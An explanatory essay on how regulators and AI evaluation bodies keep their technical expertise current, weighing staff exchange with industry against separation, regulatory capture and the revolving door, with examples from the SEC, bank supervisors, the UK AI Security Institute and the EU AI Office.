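# Keeping regulators' and evaluators' technical expertise current in a fast-moving field

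## What current expertise means, and why regulators lose it

Regulatory agencies check industries whose products most people cannot judge for themselves. Bank supervisors examine trading models, drug reviewers read clinical trials, aviation authorities certify aircraft designs, and since 2023 a few government bodies have tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. This work depends on technical expertise, which agencies have to keep renewing when their industries change quickly.

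Agency staff must judge the work of people who are usually better paid, better equipped and closer to the technology than they are. The engineers at an AI company know how they trained a model, can experiment on it whenever they like, and see its failures well before anyone outside does. A government examiner has only the access and documents the agency can obtain. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the subject knowledge to design its criteria. The paper proposes its own remedy, a way to combine the judgement of independent professionals with automated testing, so its claim calls for some caution, but others describe the same gap. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 2025 source that noted a severe shortage of US federal staff with AI expertise and attributed it to uncompetitive pay. *A Framework for the Private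 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the difficulty of hiring experts as a problem for any regulation of advanced AI, public or private.

### Obsolescence and disuse

Current expertise is knowledge and skill that match the technology and methods the industry uses now. A person can lose it without forgetting anything, because the technology and methods change. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, quotes Kaufman's 1974 definition of the problem as the degree to which professionals lack the up-to-date knowledge or skills they need to stay effective in their present or future roles. A drug reviewer might be fully current on trial statistics but years behind on gene therapy.

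Skill depreciation is the general name for the loss of a skill's value over time. It happens in two ways. In obsolescence, the field changes and the skill loses value, though the person still has it. A taxi driver who memorised a city's streets knows them as well as ever after satellite navigation arrives, but passengers have less reason to pay for the knowledge. In disuse, the person stops practising and the skill itself fades. Someone who spoke good French at school and has not used it for twenty years will struggle to order dinner in Lyon, and no change in the French language is to blame. (Terms vary: the glossary at Cedefop puts both under "obsolescence", but it too separates atrophy through insufficient use from losses due to technological change.)

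*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a clear case of obsolescence in AI regulation as it was happening. For several years, AI companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Bigger runs produced better models in a roughly predictable way, and they needed so many chips and so much electricity that governments could see who was doing them. Governments therefore based rules on the amount of computation used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order, which President Trump revoked on returning to office in 2025, set a threshold of 10^26. Then companies found that models could do better by using more computing power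 to "reason" when answering, which made the size of the pretraining run a poorer guide to a model's capabilities.

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when experts disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit, and hedged accordingly. The example holds whether or not it had, because it requires only that models had gained a source of ability besides pretraining. An official who had learned to estimate pretraining compute could still do it well, but the estimate accounted for less of what a model could do.

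Disuse depends more on how officials spend their days. An engineer who leaves a laboratory for government may spend the next few years writing guidance, sitting in meetings and reading other people's test results. Without models to train or experiments to run, the engineer's practical skill fades even if the methods don't change. Reading papers and talking to practitioners can tell an official what has changed, but only practice maintains a skill, and an official in a fast-moving field can easily need both.

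An agency can also lose expertise when skilled staff leave. Cedefop lists this "organisational forgetting" among the types of skill obsolescence. A small technical team is especially exposed, because one resignation may remove the only person who knows how to run a particular test.

### Regulatory capture

The agency could keep its expertise current by continually hiring from the industry, but it might then end up working for the industry. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Discussions of it usually start with the economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, and that the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit.

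Stigler argued that an industry can profit in four main ways from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has: it can obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hinder substitute products, or have the state enforce its prices. In his account, democracies grant these favours even though the public loses more than the industry gains, because the gains go to a few firms that know exactly what is at stake, while the losses are spread over millions of people, each of whom loses too little to find out about the policy and organise against it. The industry can also supply the votes and resources that political parties need. His standing example was the quota on oil imports, which he estimated cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices and which he thought voters would have rejected in a direct and informed vote.

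Stigler also tested the theory. In the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks could not yet match, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits. In a second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and architects, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

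Later readers have accepted the article's main insight but not the full strength of its claim. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of the article, and its main example is the "as a rule" sentence. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose restatement appears in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms. For example, an established company can more easily afford to prove a new drug safe and effective than a small one can. On this milder reading, nobody can assume that an agency is captured without examining it.

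Stigler's theory also concerns parties and legislation, and has little to do with the careers of agency staff such as examiners. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never occurs in Stigler's article. Stigler does briefly discuss regulators' incentives in his conclusion. He thought it was useless to preach to the commissioners who regulated the railroads, and that reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the carriers. A well-paid job in the industry is one way to reward commissioners for those services.

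Expertise opens two further routes to capture, and neither requires a reward. First, firms offer regulators real expertise that is entangled with the firms' own interests, a point *Law Proofing the Future* takes from work by Dal Bó, who surveyed the economics of capture. An official who cannot check the advice may follow it in good faith. The second route is cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the industry's view of the world through shared background, status and contact.

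### The revolving door and the dilemma

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. Transparency International's *Revolving Door* stresses that the term covers both directions. People who join the agency from industry bring recent knowledge and old loyalties. Officials who leave for industry take knowledge with them, and the prospect of such a move may influence how they behave while still in post. Transparency International calls for rules because this movement is open to abuse. The OECD's *Post-Public Employment*, which sets out principles for managing conflicts of interest, nevertheless credits the movement with supporting a dynamic labour market and the development of skills.

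Most rules on leaving an agency include a cooling-off period, during which the person who left may not take certain jobs or lobby the agency. Transparency International considers 12 to 18 months a reasonable minimum. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that average periods are much shorter for people leaving the US Congress and the Federal Reserve than for people leaving the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Department of Justice.

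Secondment is a more controlled kind of movement, in which an employer lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed term and expects them to return. Under NHS Scotland's *Secondment Policy* (2025), for instance, the employee takes a temporary post for a specific purpose and period but remains employed by the home organisation. An official might spend a year at a company to learn its methods, or a company engineer might spend a year working for the regulator while remaining the company's employee. Under the UK government's guidance, *Civil Service secondments and loans*, the Civil Service continues to pay the salary of anyone it lends to an outside body.

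The people with the freshest knowledge of a technology usually come from the firms an agency oversees, and they may return to those firms. Hiring them gives the agency current expertise, but they also bring friendships, habits of thought and perhaps job hopes that could soften its judgement. If the agency avoids hiring them, it may also end up dependent on the industry, because it may have to rely on the firms to explain their own products. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, places this tension at the centre of American governance, in which the federal government relies on specialised expertise that it must also regulate.

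The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, lists among its leaders a chief technology officer who previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. To find people who understood the technology, the government looked partly to those who had worked at leading AI companies, though their backgrounds don't imply bias. Caputo expects that much of the most advanced evaluation work will always happen inside the leading companies, which is part of the case for governments to develop their own evaluation skills. A body that kept its distance from those companies would have to learn about that work second-hand.

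### Regulators and evaluators

How much the dilemma matters depends on what the agency can do with its findings. A regulator can issue orders and impose fines, while an evaluator tests and reports. One agency may do both. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the US car-safety agency, which crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. For advanced AI, governments have mostly kept the two jobs apart.

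- **AISI**, the UK AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside a government department that tests leading models before and after their release and has no regulatory power.
- **CAISSI**, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, serves as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing; until autumn 2026 its name was CAISI, and before that the US AI Safety Institute.
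- **The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks.

Only the AI Office is a regulator. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out its powers. The office can demand documents from a model's developer, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and the unit that holds them has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

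A company has reason to court an evaluator that cannot fine it, because a favourable test report is valuable to the company. An evaluator without legal powers, in turn, needs the company's consent to access the model. AISI says its early access to models comes from close collaboration with AI companies. Private evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that the company controls the terms whether it opts in to an evaluation or pays for one. A regulator that can compel access avoids this dependence, but it still needs people who know what to ask for and can tell whether the answer is complete.

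### Four views and four questions of fact

People have proposed four broad responses to the dilemma. One is to exchange staff with industry, through hiring and secondment, so that people bring their knowledge with them. Another is to keep regulators apart from industry by limiting who may join and where they may work afterwards. A third is to build expertise inside the agency by training and keeping its own specialists and giving them real technical work. The fourth is to use outside experts, such as academics, auditors and private testing firms. An agency can combine these approaches. AISI, for example, already hires from industry and runs its own research programme.

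Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how quickly technical expertise goes out of date. If it lasts a decade, a career official can rely on what they learned early, but if it lasts two years, the agency needs a constant supply of new knowledge. People also disagree about whether ties to industry make regulators more lenient or former insiders catch what others miss, and whether public bodies can recruit and keep the people they need, given what AI companies pay. They also dispute which safeguards protect independence and how much expertise an agency gives up by adopting them.

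## The case for exchanging staff with industry

Much of what a regulator needs to know about an industry is never written down, because practitioners learn it on the job and have no reason to record it. A regulator can learn from a bank's paperwork how a trading model calculates risk, but probably not that the traders stopped trusting the model last spring or that somebody adjusts one of its inputs by hand every quarter. Someone who has worked on such a team would know to ask. In *Revolving Doors*, a law article about financial regulators, Jabotinsky (2021) credits recruits from industry with this practical knowledge and an understanding of how the firms work as businesses.

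On this view, courses and reading can't keep staff current, because firms may have abandoned a practice by the time anyone publishes an account of it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States, gave a similar reason for opening a fellowship to working auditors in 2026. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the fellows would bring "in-the-field perspectives on the latest technologies" and help the board anticipate what was coming.

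This knowledge goes out of date, so an agency has to keep hiring from industry. Because it has a limited number of posts, staff also have to leave, and many return to industry. Anyone who defends exchange therefore has to defend these departures as well as the hiring.

### How a future job could reward rigour

The usual objection to regulators leaving for industry is the quid pro quo hypothesis, that they go easy on firms in the hope of a job there. Defenders answer with the schooling hypothesis, that firms hire former regulators for their knowledge, so a regulator who wants an industry job does better by learning hard subjects and being rigorous. An early version of this argument appears in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995), where the economist Yeon-Koo Che argued that what a regulator learns to qualify for industry may also make her better at regulating,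 and that she may regulate more aggressively to show firms how good she is.

An invented example shows how the chance of a job in industry can encourage learning. An inspector of trading models earns a fixed salary and is deciding how many evening courses to take on a new type of model. Each course is a bigger sacrifice than the one before, because she has fewer free evenings left. Within the agency, a course is worth £5,000 to her in satisfaction and promotion prospects. It would also add £20,000 to what she could earn at a bank. She thinks she has a one in four chance of moving to one, so the higher potential pay is worth another £5,000 to her.

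| Course | Cost to her | Gain if she can never join a bank | Gain if she can |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £4,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Second | £8,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Third | £12,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |

She takes only one course if she can never join a bank, but two if she can. Suppose each course enables her to catch ten more of every hundred faulty models. The agency then catches an extra ten without raising her salary, because she takes the second course in the hope of earning a bank's salary later. A rule that cut her chance of moving to one in ten would reduce her gain from each course to £7,000, and she would drop the second one.

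Che's point about aggressiveness depends on banks being able to see the results of an inspector's work but not how much she knows. Suppose half of all inspectors are skilled, a skilled one finds a hidden flaw in 60 percent of inspections and an unskilled one in 20 percent, and a bank would pay £24,000 a year extra for a skilled one. If an inspector finds a flaw, the chance that she is skilled rises from one in two to three in four, and she is worth £18,000 a year extra to the bank. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to one in three and she is worth £8,000 extra. Finding and reporting a flaw could therefore earn her £10,000 a year more than missing it or keeping quiet about it.

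Che even found a possible benefit in collusion. A corrupt inspector has to find a flaw before she can sell her silence, so she may monitor the firm more closely, and the two don't always reach a deal. Agencies are unlikely to allow collusion for this reason, but the finding shows how far the incentives can differ from what is usually assumed.

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, reached a favourable conclusion by a different route, using a model of public utilities. A utility has to spend heavily on plant long before it earns the money back, and it may hold off if it expects the regulator to force prices down afterwards. In the model, the incentive to invest is weakest when managers and regulators serve limited terms that end together. Staggered terms and a revolving door can strengthen that incentive, because each side can respond to how the other has behaved. However, this benefit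 has little to do with expertise. A critic might also call a regulator captured if she protects a firm's returns because she will later work there.

### What the firms are paying for

Che's argument depends on why firms hire former regulators. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Revolving Doors and Corruption* (2014) explains that if firms want them only for their influence over their old agency, the benefit disappears and the revolving door generally does harm. In the example, the courses would then add nothing to the inspector's value to a bank, so she would stop after one course.

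Robert Khuzami, then director of enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in The New York Times' *Study Questions Risk Of S.E.C. Revolving Door* that a company hiring from a regulator wants expertise and also "credibility within the agency", which he said people who cut corners don't have. This only partly helps the defenders' case, because an official can earn that credibility through good work, but a firm that was buying influence would want it too.

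Data on where former officials go is hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) traced the careers of 6,430 directors and executive officers at S&P 500 companies. Of the 495 who had worked in the public sector, only 128 had joined a firm in the sector their old agency covered. This is some reassurance that officials weren't doing favours for future employers. But it also gives little support to the schooling hypothesis, because a firm that wanted technical knowledge of its own industry would presumably look for people who had regulated it. The data also leaves out lobbyists, consultants and everyone below the top of a company, which is where most former inspectors would be.

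Even if firms do pay for expertise, the reward can give regulators a reason to favour complicated rules, because they will profit from understanding them. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi noted this drawback in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015). They preferred the schooling hypothesis, in which firms hire regulators for their expertise, to quid pro quo as an explanation of job moves among US bank regulators, but warned against treating their findings as conclusive.

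In *The revolving door*, Zheng suggests that regulators may create demand for the services they will later sell. They might bring more cases, seek higher penalties, or choose flexible standards over clear rules so that firms need a specialist to interpret them. Zheng offers this as a possibility for others to test.

Two reformers wanted cooling-off periods for opposite reasons. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, Chandu Krishnan, formerly of Transparency International UK, wanted a longer one because he thought the prospect of industry jobs makes officials too timid. Mike Koehler, a law professor who writes about the US law against bribing foreign officials, wanted one because he thought it makes them too aggressive. Each could be right about different agencies. A prosecutor proves her worth by winning cases, while an official who mainly approves applications might gain more by seeming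 reasonable.

### Recruitment and Zaring's defence

Defenders also expect recruitment to be easier if staff can leave for industry. Jabotinsky argues that excellent people will accept a few years of low public pay if the experience is valuable afterwards. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) model the revolving door as a source of capture, but they accept that regulators may demand less pay when they expect a good industry job later, and that closing the door would lose this benefit.

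US banking agencies struggle to keep people. Lucca and his co-authors assembled the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators from a professional networking site. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, against 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The better educated left sooner, often for the private sector. The economists concluded that tighter limits on movement, with no other change to incentives, might make it even harder to attract and retain talent. A two-year stay is less useful to an agency when the job takes two years to learn than when a newcomer can do it at once.

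David Zaring's *Against Being Against the Revolving Door* (2013) offers the broadest defence of the revolving door. Zaring, a professor at the Wharton School, argues that most officials have many reasons to do good work, including their prospects inside government, and that good work may raise their earning power outside it. Movement in and out of government may also encourage citizens to take part in it. Zaring adds that abolishing the revolving door would raise serious legal and even constitutional questions, which economists tend to leave out.

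Zaring studied 152 prosecutors who worked in Manhattan in 2001 and, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (2014), found no statistically significant link between how aggressive they were and whether they later took private jobs. Zaring makes the strongest claims about law enforcement, where results are public and rival lawyers can judge them. It is less clear that the argument applies to a bank examiner or a model tester, whose best work may stay confidential.

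### How agencies organise exchange

Existing schemes range from staff loans to ordinary fixed-term government jobs. They differ in who pays, what happens to the person's shares and whether they have a job to return to.

Secondees keep the strongest tie to their home employer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees the conduct of financial firms, and the Bank of England have both used secondments in each direction, with people from firms working temporarily at the regulator and the regulator's staff spending time in firms. Each secondment agreement sets how long the secondment lasts and who pays the salary. Because secondees expect to return, their future pay and promotion still depend on their home employer, and they may keep any shares they have in it.

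The US National Science Foundation, which funds research, takes on visitors from universities in two ways. Under its visiting-scientist programme, academics take unpaid leave from their university and join the foundation's payroll, usually for a year or two, before going back. Other visitors stay on their university's payroll, and the foundation reimburses the university. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, recruits programme managers from companies, universities and elsewhere in government, usually for three to five years, and expects them to move on at the end. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers the people in these posts, so they can't normally decide matters that affect their own shareholdings. But neither body is mainly a regulator. Their typical conflict of interest is a grant or contract that might go to a former colleague, and officials can usually pass such a decision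 to someone else.

The SEC's Professional Accounting Fellowship brings people from industry onto the regulator's own staff. The programme began in 1972 and each fellowship lasts two years, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2018), and "career advancement" is one of the programme's stated purposes. In 2026 the SEC was still recruiting people with significant experience of auditing, advising or working for public companies (Journal of Accountancy, *SEC accepting Professional Accounting Fellow applications*). The SEC pays the fellows and applies its limits on staff shareholdings to them. They are free to return to accounting afterwards.

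The SEC gives fellows the same responsibilities as permanent members of their group for those two years. The duties listed in the vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, include working on new rules and consulting with companies and auditors. A fellow may therefore help to write a rule that her old firm, and perhaps her next one, will have to follow. The audit board's new *Audit Practitioner Fellowship* looks much the same. It makes auditors full-time PCAOB employees for two years, to work on standards, research and staff guidance.

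The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025, applies the idea on a much larger scale. FedScoop reported that the first intake would be roughly 1,000 people, ranging from early-career data scientists to companies' engineering managers. For comparison, LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts the Biden administration's AI hiring drive at around 250 people in a year. The government pays the salaries, which Fortune (2025) expected to range from $150,000 to $200,000. More than two dozen companies, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI, agreed to provide training and mentoring.

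Some of those companies also agreed to nominate engineering managers, who would take a two-year leave of absence. According to Fortune, the managers become full-time government employees under federal ethics rules but don't have to sell their shares. A leave of absence normally means having a job to return to, but early-career recruits have less security. The partner companies will consider hiring them afterwards but, as TechInformed noted, haven't firmly agreed to.

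Scott Kupor, who runs the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), promoted the US Tech Force by pointing to the job prospects that follow it. In MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent*, he tells potential recruits that after two years of service they will have Mark Zuckerberg and others "clamoring for you", a pitch based on the schooling hypothesis. He also told an interviewer, in remarks published by OPM, that the government wants talent to stay for the long term, which is hard to reconcile with expecting many of the recruits to leave after two years. Much of the Tech Force's work is building and running technology for government departments, so few of its members will be supervising their old employers. However, several partner companies sell technology to those departments, and a manager on leave from one of these companies could still influence what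 the departments buy.

AISI, the UK testing body, calls the same idea in AI a "tour of duty", in which a researcher leaves a company or university for a limited period of public service and can later return to their old career. Che's logic fits this work quite well. A researcher who finds a serious weakness in a model shows their skill to the company best able to recognise it, and AI companies need people who can find such weaknesses before release.

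The comparison with banking is weaker in one respect, because an inspector who embarrasses one bank can apply to dozens of others, while only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. A researcher who hopes to work on such models afterwards can't risk offending many of them.

### The secondee's loyalty

The main objection to exchange is that a person on loan from a firm may stay loyal to it. If the firm still pays their salary and will decide on their next promotion, they have an obvious reason to stay in its favor. Shaviro (2021), in *The Revolving Door at Treasury*, raised this worry about tax specialists who spend a few years at the US Treasury for far less than they could earn elsewhere. He asked whether their technical skills were worth "the cost of outsourcing policy choices".

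Jabotinsky's version of the objection is especially awkward for exchange because Jabotinsky defends the revolving door. Jabotinsky welcomes regulators' moves into industry, partly because they may bring an agency's habits to a firm and improve its compliance, but sees danger mostly in moves from industry into the agency. People from industry continue to identify with their old colleagues and may see regulation as an obstacle, often without noticing, and a new workplace takes a long time to change this. Someone on a short loan, with a job to return to at the old firm, may never change. Yet the people who come from industry are the ones who bring current knowledge into the agency.

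Putting someone from a company on the public payroll removes only one of their ties to it. A Tech Force manager draws a government salary but may still hold shares in the company and expect to return to it.

Defenders reply that a loyalty is easier to manage when it is open. A secondee has a known employer and return date, so the agency can publish the arrangement and keep the secondee away from that employer's affairs. The agency has no such warning about a permanent official who privately hopes for a job at the same firm. Governments already impose similar limits on recruits. Jabotinsky describes rules that President Obama issued in 2009, which for two years kept people entering government from working on matters related to their previous jobs.

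An agency can also set conditions on staff leaving for industry. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, an open revolving door is dangerous because it shows publicly that a firm is committed to rewarding lenient regulators. An earlier version of their paper found that making the move depend on the regulator's report was usually more efficient than a blanket ban. For example, an official might be free to join a firm after reporting against it, but have to wait after clearing it.

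These measures work better against favours than against shared assumptions. A secondee who can't inspect her own bank may still help draft a rule for all banks, and she will bring the industry's view of what is reasonable. An agency could have secondees advise and teach while permanent staff make the decisions, although the SEC gives its fellows the same responsibilities as everyone else. It could also limit the number of secondees. Global Anticorruption Blog suggested, in a reply to a reader, that an agency might well want some of its banking regulators to be former or future bankers, but not all of them.

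Keeping secondees away from work on their own employers is also harder in AI than in banking. A bank regulator can assign a secondee to many other banks, but an AI evaluation body that bars a secondee from testing a leading company's models excludes that person from much of its most important work.

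## The case for keeping regulators apart from industry

Critics of staff exchange think an agency can't borrow a firm's experts without taking on some of the firm's interests. A regulator could favour a firm without taking a bribe or otherwise breaking the law. She might do so because she hopes to work there, because she has come to see the world as its staff do, or because she stands to profit later from rules that are hard to follow.

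### Rewards for finding nothing

The quid pro quo hypothesis is most plausible where a regulator can help a firm by keeping quiet. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) modelled a monopoly, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which decides what the monopoly earns. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress doesn't. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof. It can't fake proof, but it can hide what it found and report that it learned nothing, and Congress can't tell whether that report is true.

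In an invented example, a water company can supply a city for $80 million a year with new equipment or $100 million with old. The city must have water either way, so Congress has to offer $100 million unless the agency proves that the equipment is new, in which case Congress pays only $80 million. Without that proof, a company with new equipment keeps the extra $20 million, so it would spend up to that much on the agency's silence. Favours are a wasteful way to pay an official, because the company has to disguise them. If each dollar of benefit to her costs the company two dollars, its best offer is worth $10 million to her.

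Congress could pay the agency a $10 million reward for proof, so that the agency earns as much by being honest as by staying silent. It could also reduce how much the company stands to gain, for example by paying the company's actual costs plus half of any saving below $100 million. The company's extra profit would then fall to $10 million and the necessary reward to $5 million, but the company would have less reason to cut its costs. In Laffont and Tirole's solution, Congress does some of both, and customers can end up paying higher prices. The public bears these costs even if the company never does the agency a favour. Laffont and Tirole compare attempts at capture to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules that prevent them to the larger part below the water.

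The model supports separation because the public does better when firms find it harder to reward the agency. If a ban on industry jobs left the water company with only favours that cost it five dollars for each dollar of benefit, its best offer would be worth $4 million instead of $10 million. But the model treats the agency's chance of discovering the truth as fixed, so it leaves out Che's point that the prospect of an industry job may lead regulators to learn more and look harder.

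Laffont and Tirole considered the hope of a later job in industry a more common inducement than bribes. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who said that an officer who managed contractors too firmly might damage his chance of a second career in the industry. Nobody has to make such an officer an offer, because officials can see whom the firm hires, as De Chiara and Schwarz argue. A bribe has to stay secret, so other officials learn nothing from it. The firm can also say, perhaps truthfully, that it hired former officials for their skill, and whistleblower protections do little when there was no agreement to report.

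In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, rewarding leniency works only if the firm deals with the agency repeatedly and cares enough about future decisions. A firm that needs only one approval has no reason to reward anyone after getting it. Studies measuring leniency have found signs of such favours among patent examiners, though some studies of other regulators suggest the opposite.

### How regulators come to think like bankers

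In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, claiming that its credit card late fees broke state law. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business because the rules there suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

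The law professor James Kwak opens *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) with this case. Officials at the agency could sincerely believe that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper, and Kwak doesn't claim that any of them wanted a job at Citibank. He asks why US bank regulators so often found the industry's side of such arguments convincing in the two decades before the 2008 crisis, and suggests that identity, status and relationships all played a part.

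People trust those they see as members of their own group, even when the group was formed by chance. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Bank regulators and bank lobbyists had much more in common, because people often moved between the two jobs. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Few people had joined a banking agency to protect consumers, since no federal agency had that as its main task until Congress created one in 2010. When a team from this new consumer bureau visited a large bank, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regulator, which kept staff at the bank.

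Status matters because people tend to adopt the ideas of those they admire, even on subjects the admired person knows little about. Before 2008 bankers were rich and glamorous, and several winners of the Nobel Prize in economics advocated efficient markets and financial innovation. Regulators had to decide whether banks could use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital to hold against losses. The old rules were plainly crude because they treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan. Even an official who didn't understand the mathematics of the new models could see that famous economists supported them.

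Regulators find it harder to act against people they meet regularly. Consumer groups could benefit from this as much as banks, but banks can afford to keep meeting with them. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90 percent of his agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months. Groups that had campaigned for reform while Congress was debating it couldn't match that many meetings once the agencies began writing the detailed rules.

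Kwak concedes that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. Presidents who favoured deregulation appointed officials who agreed with them, and the arguments for free markets were plausible enough to persuade people on their merits. The theory also doesn't predict that every agency will side with industry. People who join the US Environmental Protection Agency probably already hold strong views about protecting the environment, and Kwak suggests that this helps explain the agency's reputation for independence.

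If Kwak is right, though, cultural capture is harder to prevent than an exchange of favours. A regulator who has absorbed a bank's view of the world may not know where her opinions came from, so she has no conflict of interest to declare.

### Complicated rules as an investment

The schooling hypothesis holds that regulators who hope for industry jobs have a reason to learn, but the economist Elise Brezis questions what this leads them to learn. Her *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door* (2017) argues that unlawful capture can't explain most of the revolving door, and proposes instead a market for "bureaucratic capital", the knowledge and contacts that regulators build up by creating unnecessary rules and cultivating junior officials. Regulators know the loopholes in the rules they designed, and firms will pay them for that knowledge after they leave office.

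Suppose the inspector of trading models from the schooling argument could spend her evenings in either of two ways, each of which would add £20,000 to what a bank might pay her. She could take a course that makes her better at her job, or she could design a reporting form so full of exceptions that only she understands it. The public gets better inspections from the course, but the form catches no faulty models and takes up every bank's time. Che's argument works only if the knowledge that banks pay for also improves supervision.

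Brezis and Joël Cariolle (2019) develop the idea in *The revolving door, state connections, and inequality of influence*, arguing that the revolving door favours some financial firms over others. In the 2017 version of their paper, a firm benefits from bureaucratic capital only if it has more than its rivals. If every bank hires an equally well-connected former official, none gains an advantage and all have wasted their money. In practice, large banks can borrow more cheaply and outbid small ones for these officials. A regulator creates more bureaucratic capital when firms pay more for it and when she expects a longer career in industry.

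They also traced 304 people who had moved between government and the 20 biggest US commercial banks, some as far back as the 1930s. The five banks with the highest revenue accounted for about 79 percent of these people. Former officials were more likely to join one of the five if they had spent longer in government or worked at a key regulator. This suggests that the biggest banks attract more experienced officials, but the data covers only posts and years of service, so it can't show why the banks hire them. A bank looking for expertise would also prefer a veteran of the Federal Reserve.

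Brezis doesn't treat the theory as a reason for separation. In another paper, Brezis concludes that governments should regulate the revolving door where the danger is corrupt capture, but that models of bureaucratic capital support allowing it. Critics of exchange could answer that a regulator who can never sell her knowledge of a bad rule has no financial reason to write one. That is true in the model, but a ban would also make the evening course worth less, because its value would no longer include the bank's £20,000.

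### Who sets the agenda

These incentives may do less harm among junior staff, because their colleagues check their work. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, make this argument about the SEC, where staff work closely together and answer to several levels of review, so a lawyer who wanted to go easy on a future employer would struggle to do it alone. The heads of the SEC's divisions have more freedom because they decide which problems their staff pursue, and review can't do much about cases that nobody opened.

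Until the early 1980s the SEC usually promoted its division heads from its own staff. From the late 1990s it increasingly recruited them from private practice, a change that Cox and Thomas call disquieting. They accept that research on whether departing staff have weakened the agency is inconclusive, but their argument concerns the elite lawyers who have clients and former partners in the industry when they take the top jobs. The head of an AI evaluation body has discretion similar to an SEC division head's, deciding which dangers to test for and how much testing is enough.

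Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC until January 2017, had alternated between working as a prosecutor and working at Debevoise & Plimpton, a law firm where her clients included large financial institutions. She returned to the firm soon after leaving the SEC. As chair, she had to withdraw from more than four dozen cases because of conflicts involving her former firm and clients or her husband's law firm. The New York Times reported that this sometimes delayed settlements and, in at least one case, made a lighter punishment possible. The SEC had followed the rules on conflicts of interest, but it went without her judgement in many of the cases where her experience might have been useful.

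### Scarce experts and few employers

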